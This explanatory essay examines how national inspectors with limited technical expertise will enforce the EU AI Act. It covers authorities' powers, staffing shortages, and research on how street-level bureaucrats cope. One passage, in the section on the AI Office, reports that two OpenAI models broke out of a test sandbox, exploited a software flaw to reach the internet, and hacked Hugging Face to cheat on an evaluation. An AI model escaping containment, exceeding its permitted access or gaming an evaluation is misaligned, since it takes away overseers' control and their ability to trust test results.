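# How Front-Line Inspectors Will Apply AI Safety Rules with Limited Expertise

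## The rules, the officials who apply them, and the choices left to them

AI safety inspection means checking AI systems, case by case, against the law that governs them. In the European Union that law is mainly the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, places the heaviest duties on a group of "high-risk" uses, requires a notice or label for certain other systems, and imposes hardly any duties on most software. National authorities enforce most of these rules. Front-line inspectors are the people in those authorities who open, examine and decide individual cases, and many of them will have little technical training in AI.

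Suppose that in the spring of 2028 a job applicant with forty rejections suspects that the software sorting the CVs marks down anyone with a gap in employment. The applicant complains to the national authority, as anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may do. In *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the European Commission expects such complaints to be "an essential contribution" to enforcement. An inspector writes to the software company and receives a 200-page file. It contains a description of the model, a list of risks, tables of error rates, and a bias test with nearly equal results for men and women, but it does not mention employment gaps.

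The inspector must now decide whether the tool counts as high-risk, and whether responsibility for it lies with the company that sent the file or the employer who changed the settings. The inspector must also judge whether the 200 pages show that the tool meets the requirements. If there is doubt, the inspector can accept the company's test, ask for the data behind it, or have someone run the tool. Finally, the inspector must close the case, demand a correction, or take the product off the market. The law answers some of these questions, but for the rest it only supplies terms for the inspector to use.

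### From the company's own check to the inspector's

An AI system is high-risk if it falls under either of two lists in the Act. Annex III lists uses, such as biometric identification, exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system falls under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside check before sale. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the employer.

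Most of the checking happens before any official is involved. The provider writes the technical documentation, which describes the system and shows how it meets the requirements (Article 11 and Annex IV). It then carries out a conformity assessment, the check before sale that the system meets them (Article 43). For a hiring tool, the provider does this alone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirms in its recitals that biometrics is the only Annex III category that involves a notified body, a private or public organisation officially authorised to assess other people's systems. Even for biometrics, a provider that has fully applied official technical standards may assess its own system. AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law, which often requires a notified body.

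Once satisfied, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47), puts the CE mark on the system (Article 48) and enters it in an EU database (Article 49). No official reads the file at this point, so registration does not mean approval. An inspector can learn from the database entry that a system exists and who is behind it, but not whether it works.

Market surveillance, the checking of products once they are on sale or in use, begins only after that. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) distinguishes notifying authorities, which appoint the bodies that check systems beforehand, from market surveillance authorities, which check systems afterwards. No outside body checks the hiring tool beforehand, so there is only the company's word. The inspector may well be the first outsider to read the file who has any power to reject it.

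Technical standards would make that reading easier. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so an inspector can check the file against numbered clauses. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then only one standard was out, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Without them, an inspector has to work from the wording of the Act. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the inspector has to decide what is appropriate for ranking CVs.

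### Which official gets the file

Different authorities oversee different kinds of AI system. Under the European Commission's published text of the amended *Article 74*, the authority that already polices a regulated product normally oversees the AI in it too. Financial supervisors oversee the systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. For police, border, migration, justice and election uses, governments must choose their data protection authority or an equally independent body. Hiring tools are in none of these groups, so each country chooses who will inspect them.

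The national contact points named so far vary widely. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them, Marcelin counted eight of 27 countries on the European Commission's list. The list includes Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre, the communications regulators of Lithuania and Cyprus, an Irish government minister and a Spanish agency created for AI. A contact point need not handle every case itself, but the same hiring tool could go to a consumer lawyer in Riga or a specialist in Spain, and they would probably assess it differently.

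The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, will handle some cases instead of national inspectors. Since the 2026 amendments, it alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model (the kind behind a chatbot) when one company or corporate group made both the model and the system. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The rule on shared developers covers hiring, but not regulated products, critical infrastructure or a few public-sector and financial uses. The AI Office therefore examines a company that sells a CV-ranking product built on its own large language model, while the national authority examines a start-up that rents the same model and sells a rival product. The national authority also supervises an employer who uses either product, unless the employer belongs to the provider's group. A national inspector who suspects a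 problem with a system that the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### What an inspector can demand

Inspectors get their powers from two laws. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 is the EU's general law on product inspection, written for products such as toys and toasters. Article 74 of the AI Act extends it to AI systems, and the Act also adds powers specific to software. The table lists the powers that matter most in a case like the hiring tool.

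| What the authority can do | Where the power comes from | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and technical information | Art. 14(4)(a), Reg. 2019/1020 | The material bears on compliance |
| Inspect on site without notice; obtain samples and take them apart | Art. 14(4)(d) and (j), Reg. 2019/1020 | Art. 74(5) of the AI Act allows both at a distance |
| See all documentation and the training, validation and testing data, if need be through a live connection | Art. 74(12), AI Act | High-risk systems only, and no more than the task needs |
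| Read the source code | Art. 74(13), AI Act | Reasoned request, plus the two conditions below |
| Organise technical testing for a body that protects fundamental rights | Art. 77(3), AI Act | The documents do not settle whether an infringement occurred |
| Evaluate a system against the whole Act | Art. 79(2), AI Act | Sufficient reason to think it presents a risk |
| Order correction, withdrawal or recall | Art. 79(2), AI Act | The evaluation finds non-compliance |
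| Ban or restrict the system nationally | Art. 79(5), AI Act | The company has not corrected the fault adequately in time |
| Act on formal faults, such as a missing declaration or registration | Art. 83, AI Act | The fault exists; no proof of harm needed |

Source code is the hardest item for an authority to obtain. Access must be necessary to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and the authority must first have exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. To show that testing was not enough, someone must have tested the system or at least be able to explain why a test would not settle the matter. An office whose inspectors have too little technical training to do either will find it hard to use this power.

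The other conditions are looser. *Article 79*, in the European Commission's edition, requires an authority to evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk. The authority must judge what is sufficient, and one complaint about employment gaps might or might not be enough. Risk here covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so it can include the risk from a hiring tool. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation, but once the authority finds non-compliance, the company gets at most 15 working days to correct the system, withdraw it (stop supplying it) or recall it (get it back from customers or switch it off). Any correction must cover every such system the company has made available across the EU.

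If the company does too little, the authority can restrict the product in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other governments. The notice must state a ground, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists four: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a breach of the transparency rules, or a defect in the technical standards themselves. If nobody objects within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice, the measure is treated as justified. An inspector's view of one product can therefore bind a company well beyond one country, which gives inspectors reason to be careful and perhaps to hesitate.

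### What applies now, and what does not yet

The hiring case above takes place in 2028 because the duties it involves do not apply in 2026. Under the new Article 113, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Many secondary accounts still give the original start date of 2 August 2026, which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to start. Legislators said they delayed the rules because both the standards and the national authorities were late.

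The rest of the timetable is largely unchanged. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, except for fines for providers of general-purpose models. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the general date is still 2 August 2026. The surveillance powers in Articles 74 and 79 apply from that date too. New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

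Inspectors therefore have most of their powers before most of the rules they will enforce apply. The articles on conformity assessment and registration nominally apply already, because they are in Section 5 of the high-risk chapter and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3. But they have no practical effect yet, because the postponed sections contain the definition of a high-risk system and the provider's duties. An inspector who looked into a CV-sorting tool today could ask whether it infers applicants' emotions from video, which may fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, but could not fault the company for a weak technical file.

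Older systems will also complicate inspections after 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies if even one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on sale or in use before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and the prohibitions cover old and new systems alike. Hiring software changes often. A company that sold its first copy in 2026 and has retrained the model every few months since will say that the design is the same, and an inspector will have to decide whether the retraining changed it significantly.

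No authority has yet examined a provider's file under the high-risk duties, because those duties do not yet apply to any provider. Forecasts of how inspectors will examine these files therefore have to rely on evidence from inspectors in other fields and from the few AI rules already in use.

### Why the inspector's habits matter

The standard account of such officials is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public official who deals directly with the people a policy affects and has substantial discretion in doing so. His main examples were teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers. He argued that these officials shape policy as well as carry it out, because the law promises something in general terms, there is never enough time or money to deliver it to everyone, and supervisors see little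 of what happens in each case. The officials' many small decisions, and the routines behind them, determine what the public gets.

Discretion is an official's freedom, within the rules, to choose among actions or not to act. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis insisted in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that it includes the choice not to act. In inspection, that choice may be the larger part of discretion, and it is easy to miss. When nobody follows up a complaint, there is no decision to appeal and often no record that anyone made a choice.

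Coping is how officials manage demands that exceed their time, knowledge or other resources. An inspector with too many files might take the easy ones first or rely on a checklist. These methods can be the only way to get through the week, and some work well.

Goal displacement occurs when the procedures or measures meant to serve an organisation's purpose replace that purpose. In a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials learn to follow rules so faithfully that following them becomes the goal. In AI inspection, an authority might come to count complete files instead of safe systems. Companies would soon notice and could respond with paper compliance, producing documents that satisfy the form of a rule while the system fails to meet the rule's purpose.

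Researchers have long applied Lipsky's ideas to inspectors. For *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), Keith Hawkins followed water pollution officers in England and found that they spent their time negotiating with polluters and prosecuted only as a last resort, whatever the statute seemed to promise. AI inspectors fit Lipsky's definition less neatly, because much of their work will consist of reading documents and examining systems remotely, and they may never meet anyone from the company. But Lipsky's argument depends less on face-to-face meetings than on working conditions that AI inspectors are likely to share: individual cases, vague standards, scarce resources and weak supervision.

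The comparison with welfare offices does not hold for the position of the client. A claimant usually needs something from the caseworker, has little money to fight a refusal, and must disclose the many private details the caseworker asks for to get a decision. Lipsky called such clients nonvoluntary because they cannot go elsewhere, but they still come to the office themselves. The software company did not ask for the inspector's attention and would usually prefer to avoid it. It may have lawyers and engineers, and it has a right to be heard before the authority acts against it. Most importantly, it knows the system far better than the inspector does. The inspector can demand documents, but has to know which ones to ask for and then depends on the company to explain them.

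In the hiring case, the law protects the applicants, but they take no part in the exchange between inspector and company, and most will never learn that software ranked them low. In a welfare office, by contrast, the official deals directly with the person the policy is supposed to help, who has every reason to complain if wrongly refused. The company will object if the inspector is too harsh, but quite possibly nobody will notice if the inspector is too lenient.

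## Staff, skills and workload in the authorities

In June 2026, ten months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, six EU countries had still not chosen any office that could open a complaint like the job applicant's, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act country by country. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 governments had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Some were delayed because the work was unfinished, as in France, which reportedly struggled to divide the powers among its regulators, and Luxembourg, where parliament was still reading the bill. An early election slowed Germany down.

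### Which countries have named an authority

Counts for 2026 range from eight countries to all 27 because they measure different things. The European Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries in mid-April 2026, three of which (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) still awaited a final national decision. The list undercounted, because it had no entry for Denmark or Finland, which already had laws in force. The Future of Life Institute counted nine countries in mid-June that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Only five countries appear in both counts.

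The figure of 27 refers to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection offices. They can demand documents under the Act, but this does not make them market surveillance authorities. Counting plans as well as laws also raises the number. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from the ADAPT research centre in Ireland, classes only 6.6% of the jurisdictions it covers as pending or undefined. Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, so by the end of that month at least ten countries had both authorities in place.

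The table follows the Future of Life Institute's list of 17 June 2026, with two additions. The German entry comes from an announcement by the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy. The number of French bodies comes from *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026), an analysis published by Oxford University's school of government.

| Country | Who inspects | Legal position |
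|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Digital government agency, data protection authority, court administration | Law in force since 2 August 2025 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a National AI Office planned to coordinate them | Designated by statutory instrument in 2025 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law in force since 10 October 2025 |
| Finland | Existing regulators, including those for energy, transport and medicines | Law in force since 1 January 2026 |
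| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, plus sector and state authorities | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Spain | AI agency created in 2023, plus sector authorities | Agency designated; further law in draft |
| Poland | One new commission, KRiBSI | Lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026 |
| France | 14 existing bodies | Bill proposed |
| Netherlands | Ten sector authorities | Draft law published in April 2026 |

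Finland's inspectors got their powers 23 months before the duties on hiring tools begin, which gives them time to learn, but their designation alone does not show that they are using that time. Euronews (2025) reported that when Ireland named its 15 bodies in September 2025, the government called itself one of the few that were fully ready to enforce the rules. Naming the bodies settled who would be responsible, but not whether they had anyone who could examine an AI system.

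### How many people

In March, Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung) sent parliament a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), that puts the Bundesnetzagentur's staffing need at 43 posts. Of these, 33.2 are for specialist work and 9.8 are for support such as personnel and IT.

The bill also lists the minutes of work behind each task. At 96,000 minutes a year per post, about 18 of the 43 posts would do market surveillance, which covers the hiring tool. Complaints would take about six posts, and tests of high-risk systems another six. About five would go to business support, including a regulatory sandbox where companies try out systems under supervision. A competence centre that advises all the other German authorities would get four posts, and fines would get fewer than two.

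Eighteen posts provide roughly 28,500 working hours a year. If examining one system carefully took 200 hours, to use an illustrative figure, the agency could examine about 140 systems a year if it did nothing else. The bill does not estimate how long an examination would actually take. Federal authorities found the work hard to estimate because they often had no comparable earlier cases, and the government concluded that a description of a typical case would only seem precise.

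The government also calculated how many posts other federal bodies need: 13 for the information security office, eight for an agency that advises the security services on algorithms, five for the occupational safety institute and 4.6 for the data protection commissioner. The financial supervisor's estimated workload converts to about 20 posts, and the anti-discrimination agency's to 2.5. In June, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the German parliament's budget committee, raised the number of posts needed at the Bundesnetzagentur by two, bringing the federal total to just under 100.

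Germany's 16 states will do most of the country's inspecting. They already police many ordinary products, from technical appliances to farm goods, and now take on the AI inside them. Their market surveillance work amounts to about 170 posts, a figure extrapolated from states that do roughly three quarters of it. The federal government expects 86% of those hours to come from the *gehobener Dienst*, a civil-service grade that normally requires a bachelor's degree, and the rest from the senior grade above it. At the Bundesnetzagentur, the senior grade supplies 73% of the hours. Grade is a poor measure of whether someone understands machine learning, but the difference suggests that the Bundesnetzagentur will get the harder cases. State officials may be very good at checking products such as power tools after ten years of doing so, but may never have seen a training dataset.

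All these figures are calculated needs, and nobody has promised the posts. Schäfer and colleagues left the details to the budget negotiations of the coming years. Four weeks after the law took effect, Moraht (2026) reported in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("Supervision without supervisors") that the federal government planned no further posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's work on services and platforms. Moraht called the gap between planned and needed posts huge. The agency also enforces the EU's laws on online platforms and data sharing, so AI cases may have to compete with that work for existing staff.

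### People, technical skill and knowledge of the sector

Hiring more staff would solve only part of the problem. If an authority has too few people, the complaint about the CV-sorting tool waits in a queue. Even with enough people, inspectors with little technical skill would see nearly equal results for men and women but could not tell whether the company had tested enough applicants for the comparison to be reliable. A data scientist could tell, but might not think to ask about employment gaps, which someone who knows recruitment would connect with parental leave and long illness.

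The Bundesregierung wrote in the bill that its own competence centre, which other authorities are supposed to turn to, cannot make sense of the Act's general requirements without outside experts. It explained that internal staff often know a good deal about AI in general but lack depth in particular branches. The government expects to need fewer outside experts once its staff have learned more. It also wants authorities to automate some of their work with AI and expects savings from that in the medium term, but it warned that officials must first acquire new skills.

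AI specialists are hard to hire because many other employers want them. The bill estimates that a senior official's work costs the state €67.60 an hour, or about €108,000 a year for a full post, and the official earns less than that. Króliński compares this with financial supervision, where writers have argued for pooling specialists because public bodies cannot match private salaries. An AI authority must also compete for staff with the companies it inspects.

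Sector knowledge is easier to find than technical skill, since officials who understand medical devices or bank lending already work for the state. The difficulty is combining the two. The AI Act's Annex I covers 20 product laws, and the German government expects to need separate AI expertise for the fields those laws govern. Data protection authorities know fundamental rights well, but the AI Act takes the form of product regulation, and in the government's view they have no experience of that.

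### One office or many

Poland plans to concentrate its AI specialists in a new Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI), which would be the country's only market surveillance authority for AI. Króliński traces this choice to the government's impact assessment, which argued that building AI expertise separately in every regulator would cost too much and that the regulators would compete for the same few experts. The German government gave much the same reasons for not assigning the most sensitive cases, such as policing and border control, to the data protection commissioner, and added that two authorities might interpret the Act differently.

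A single office, however, has to understand every sector, from hospitals to schools to banks. Poland's bill would address this by giving other regulators seats on the commission. Króliński lists the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms. They would help with a credit-scoring system but much less with a hiring tool. The bill would also create an advisory council of nine to 15 outside experts, but they would be unpaid and their opinions would not bind the commission.

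A single office also depends on one budget, which a finance ministry can cut. Earlier Polish drafts gave KRiBSI its own bureau with separate legal status. After the finance ministry objected to the cost, the February 2026 draft moved the staff who would do the daily work into the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The commission would therefore depend on that ministry for staff and money, even though it is supposed to oversee the ministry's policies independently.

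Poland also plans to let companies ask KRiBSI for a binding opinion on how the Act applies to their product, including whether it counts as high-risk. This would spare companies a lot of uncertainty, but the opinions would presumably have to come from the same few specialists who are needed for inspections. Opinions could then take priority over inspections, because companies will chase the specialists for answers, and a job applicant who never learned that an employer used the software won't press them to inspect it. Germany faces similar pressure to put advice to companies first. Klaus Müller, the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, called the agency "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem".

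The law firm CMS's article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* argues that AI is now so much a part of ordinary goods and services that no single authority could supervise all of it. Spreading the work also makes use of existing knowledge, since a medical device inspector already knows how faulty devices injure patients and which manufacturers cut corners. Companies also like the arrangement because they keep the officials they already deal with.

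The weakness of dividing enforcement among many bodies is the number of specialists it could require. If each of France's 14 bodies wanted just two people able to test a model, so that one could check the other's work, France would need 28, and some of them might see very few AI cases in a year. In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), a response to an early draft of the German law, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband doubted that every state data protection authority could find the staff, and expected enforcement to differ from one state to the next. The association's members would be subject to that enforcement and have an interest in dealing with one office, but the worry about staff fits the government's own account of the shortage.

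The better arrangement probably depends on the product. Where a regulator already inspects the product the AI is built into, as with medical devices, it makes sense for that regulator to keep the case and borrow a specialist. Hiring software has no such regulator in most countries. Equality bodies and labour inspectorates know about discrimination at work, but few have inspected software as a product. Spreading the work on hiring software across authorities therefore adds little sector knowledge and still divides the specialists.

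Germany has tried to get both advantages. Existing authorities keep responsibility for the products they already oversee, the Bundesnetzagentur takes the areas nobody covered before, including some AI used to manage workers, and the competence centre helps all of them with difficult cases. The plan looks sensible, but the March bill gave the centre only four posts, about one for every equivalent of 43 market surveillance posts in the states. Parliament then asked the centre to also provide training and recommendations on how to check systems. State inspectors who need help with a difficult case may have to wait some time for an answer.

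### The AI Office and the first enforcement actions

The EU's AI Office has found it easier to concentrate its specialists because it supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, twice the number of posts Germany calculated for market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur. The unit can also focus on one kind of technology from a fairly small group of developers, while a national inspector might have to deal with systems as different as those used to score exams and run a power grid.

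Thirty-six may still be too few. That same month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Officials investigating such an incident have to reconstruct what the models did and judge whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

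On 1 September 2026, a month after receiving its new powers, the Commission took its first reported step under them by sending information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Reading the replies takes a great deal of expertise, far more than sending the requests. If the evaluation unit handled all the replies, it would have about one person per company. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first real test of the rules.

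We can infer little from this about national inspectors, who deal with different companies under different rules. They have also had less to enforce, mainly the prohibitions, and an authority cannot enforce even those until it has powers under national law. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur received these powers almost 18 months after the first prohibitions took effect.

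## How officials cope when the work exceeds their means

An authority with too few staff still has to close its cases, and a Dutch benefits reform shows how its officials may cope. In 2004, when about 10% of the Dutch workforce was on disability benefits, insurance physicians had to reassess some 340,000 recipients against stricter criteria in a short time. *Handling stress during policy implementation* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2013) reports that some physicians went through clients' problems less systematically and did not consult the family doctor or a specialist, while others said they still did good work, for instance because they talked to their manager. As a result, some claimants were examined less thoroughly than others under the same law.

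Both responses are forms of coping. Almost none of the research on coping concerns software, so forecasting how AI inspectors will behave requires establishing what causes coping and whether the same causes will be present in their offices.

### How shortcuts become policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky looked for the cause in the structure of the job, starting with resources, which never catch up with demand in this kind of work. A legal aid lawyer might represent 80 to 100 clients but work actively on only a dozen or so of their cases. An observer in one criminal court found that 72% of cases took a minute or less. Adding staff helps less than expected, because more people seek a service when it is easier to get. Lipsky compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted more drivers until the traffic jams returned. In theory, demand for a free public service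 has no limit, so Lipsky concluded that agencies must ration what they provide, either by capping the total or by deciding who gets how much.

Complaints about AI could follow the same pattern. The German government calculated that handling complaints at the Bundesnetzagentur would take about six posts, or about 9,600 working hours a year. If, hypothetically, 2,400 complaints arrived, each would get four hours. If a well-advertised online form brought in four times as many, each would get one hour, which is hardly enough to read a 200-page file. The number of complaints might also stay low because most rejected applicants never learn that software ranked them, so a low number would not be evidence that the software was fair.

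Street-level agencies also tend to have vague or conflicting goals. Article 1 of the AI Act calls for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and for support for innovation. It does not specify how much bias testing an inspector can reasonably expect from a start-up with eight employees. Sometimes nobody knows how to reach a goal. Lipsky gave the example of prison officials, who are responsible for rehabilitating offenders although experts do not agree on what reduces reoffending. He added that officials often see such a gap in knowledge as a personal failing. An AI inspector may likewise feel undertrained, although no course can teach an agreed test for "appropriate" accuracy until the standards exist.

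Performance is hard to measure too. A supervisor can count closed files but not the applicants whom a thorough inspection protected from discrimination. That makes it difficult to tell a sensible shortcut from a harmful one.

Under these conditions, officials simplify. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, an early version of the argument, Lipsky (1969) distinguished simplifications, the mental categories that make a situation easier to handle, from routines, the habitual ways of doing a task. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight and has no time to find out who started it arrests both people. This routine saves time and spares the officer some worry about arresting the wrong person. But officials cannot handle everything by routine. Lipsky wrote that a drill sergeant can get a whole platoon to march without knowing anything about the recruits, whereas a street-level bureaucrat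 is supposed to respond to each person individually while still dealing with large numbers of people.

The argument matters for regulation because officials' routines become the policy. If officers always arrest both fighters, the town's policy is to arrest anyone in a fight, regardless of the statute's provisions on self-defence. Similarly, if inspectors regularly accept whichever bias test a provider has chosen, providers in effect choose their own test, even though nobody in Brussels would have decided that and no document would record it.

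Lipsky wrote that, at best, officials develop routines for handling large numbers of people fairly and more or less successfully. At worst, they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes.

### Towards, away from or against the client

Later researchers tried to sort these responses more systematically. Lipsky had grouped them by whether the official changes the demand from clients, the aims of the job, or the official's view of the clients. Tummers and colleagues objected that these groups overlap and leave gaps. Talking a problem over with a colleague, for example, fits none of them. Two years later, *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies from 1981 to 2014 and classified coping by its direction relative to the client.

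Officials who move towards clients cope in the client's favour. They bend or break rules, give some clients priority, look for a lasting solution or use their own time and money. One social worker gave an unemployed client money for food. Officials who move away from clients avoid meaningful contact, either by rationing ("the office is very busy today, please return tomorrow") or by routinizing. *Decision-making at the frontline* (Vink, Tummers and colleagues, 2015) defines routinizing as dealing with citizens in a standard way. Officials who move against clients confront them, either through aggression or by following rules rigidly, as when a teacher sends every pupil caught with a phone straight to the office.

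*Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances* (Tummers, 2015) breaks down the review's results by profession. The percentages are shares of the coping that researchers described, so they do not measure how many officials cope or how often.

| Profession | Towards clients | Away from clients | Against clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Healthcare professionals | 57% | 39% | 4% |
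| Social workers | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Police officers | 37% | 22% | 41% |

Tummers concludes that most street-level bureaucrats help their clients even under stress, and that the stereotype of the lazy official is wrong. The table supports this for teachers and healthcare professionals. Among social workers, though, moving away is slightly more common than moving towards, and among police officers moving against is the largest group. Tummers suggests that this is because teaching and medicine are traditionally helping professions, while the police, and increasingly social workers, also sanction and discipline people. Inspectors do too, so the police figures may be the better guide to how they will cope, although AI inspectors have no reason to fear violence from providers.

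Recruitment could also affect how officials cope. *Serving Clients When the Server Crashes* (Tummers and Rocco, 2015) studied workers who helped Americans sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. When the computer systems failed, these workers bent rules and worked overtime. One described eighteen-hour days, and some of that worker's colleagues quit. But federal officials had chosen to fund helpers from legal aid and social service organisations, as the regulator Sally McCarty pointed out in a commentary that Tummers quotes. People from that background may already have been inclined to work such long hours.

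An AI inspector's client is not obvious. An inspector who spends a weekend helping a provider repair its technical documentation moves towards the company, while one who spends it building test CVs with gaps in employment moves towards the applicants. A study of teachers would count both kinds of extra work as generous, because the pupils teachers deal with are also the people the service exists for. In AI inspection the two can have opposite effects, and the company is the one that will be in contact with the inspector. The finding that officials tend to help clients is therefore not reassuring here, and could even be a cause for concern.

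### The job or the person

In *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), a review of 165 studies, Ofek Edri-Peer and Nissim Cohen added a fourth family to the classification, moving with clients, in which officials deliberately involve clients in the work and cooperate with them towards the policy's goals. They found that organisational and environmental factors were linked to most coping behaviours, but personal factors, which studies often emphasise, were not.

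That fits Lipsky's view that the job shapes officials' behaviour more than their character does. An authority that wants its inspectors to behave differently would therefore probably do better to change their caseloads and procedures than to look for people who handle pressure better.

A second review, *Street-level bureaucrats' cognitive coping during public service delivery* (Edri-Peer and Cohen, 2026), complicates this. It examined 129 studies of how officials cope mentally, through methods such as empathy, cynical reasoning, emotional detachment, sorting people into categories and moral licensing, in which someone who has behaved well feels entitled to behave less well afterwards. It found that personal factors mattered most, and it links these ways of thinking to behaviour such as rationing and aggression.

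The two results are compatible if the organisation mostly determines what an official can do, while the official's own outlook affects how they see the choices that remain. For example, one inspector might think of rejected applicants as people who lost a fair chance at a job, while another with the same queue has decided that large companies always go unpunished. Both have to leave some complaints waiting, but they may choose different ones or leave them for different lengths of time. If so, personal factors have an indirect effect that a review of behaviour alone could easily miss.

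Neither review settles whether detachment or rationing comes first. Lipsky described officials who start with high hopes, meet impossible caseloads, and either leave or lower their expectations. After ten years, such an office would be full of detached people. A researcher who surveyed it then would find detachment and rationing together, and might blame the officials for rationing that the workload had produced.

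### What inspectors do when they are unsure

Most of this evidence comes from schools, welfare offices and police forces. Van de Walle and Raaphorst (2019) call inspectors an understudied group, and their book, *Inspectors and Enforcement at the Front Line of Government*, collects work on fields such as taxation, animal welfare, building standards and chemical safety.

Tax is probably the closest of these to AI, because a tax inspector also works from documents prepared by a better-informed party. In a 2018 article, *How to prove, how to interpret and what to do?*, Nadine Raaphorst analysed stories that Dutch tax officials told in interviews about cases in which they were unsure. Some lacked information, and others had it but did not know how to interpret it. The officials also described cases in which they understood the situation but did not know how to act, so they had to improvise.

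All three problems can arise with the hiring tool. The inspector may not know whether the training data included people with career breaks. Once the data arrive, it may be unclear whether a six-point lower average score for those people is unfair or reflects something relevant to the job. An inspector who decides it is unfair must still choose between speaking informally with the provider and starting a formal evaluation. A data scientist would help a great deal with the first problem and somewhat with the second. Technical training helps much less with the third, which an authority can address better with clear internal guidance and a supervisor who will support the inspector's decision.

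Officials who are unsure also look for signs that a case is sound. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Potsdam, Doering found that public employees give preferential treatment to citizens who are well prepared and can persuade them that an application is likely to succeed. A large provider with a compliance department will usually be better prepared than a start-up and submit a better-looking file. The quality of the file is some evidence about the company, but it may depend more on the consultants who wrote it.

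Officials also struggle when they stop believing in the policy. Researchers call this policy alienation, a sense of being disconnected from the policy one has to carry out, either because one has no influence over it or because it seems to do no good. Tummers and colleagues report that many of the Dutch physicians felt it because the reassessments conflicted with what they saw as their duty to care for clients. Kim Loyens's *Law enforcement and policy alienation* (2015) applies the idea to enforcement and examines how Belgian labour inspectors and federal police officers cope with it. A labour inspector could face such a conflict when an inspection meant to stop exploitation leaves the exploited worker facing deportation.

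AI inspectors could feel this way for less dramatic reasons, such as the exemption for older systems. An inspector may believe that a widely used but exempt hiring tool is unfair, yet only be able to write to its maker's smaller competitors about their newer products. That inspector may well conclude that the work is pointless, and would probably do the minimum and keep the file in order.

### Predictions about an AI inspector

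These findings yield predictions that a researcher with access to case files could check. All the predictions in the table are inferences from other fields.

| Practice | What an AI inspector might do | Evidence that would support the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rationing | Answer complaints slowly, or ask complainants for proof they cannot get | Waiting times and abandoned complaints rise with cases per inspector |
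| Routinizing | Send the same questionnaire to the maker of a CV ranker and the maker of an exam scorer | Nearly identical letters, with few follow-up questions |
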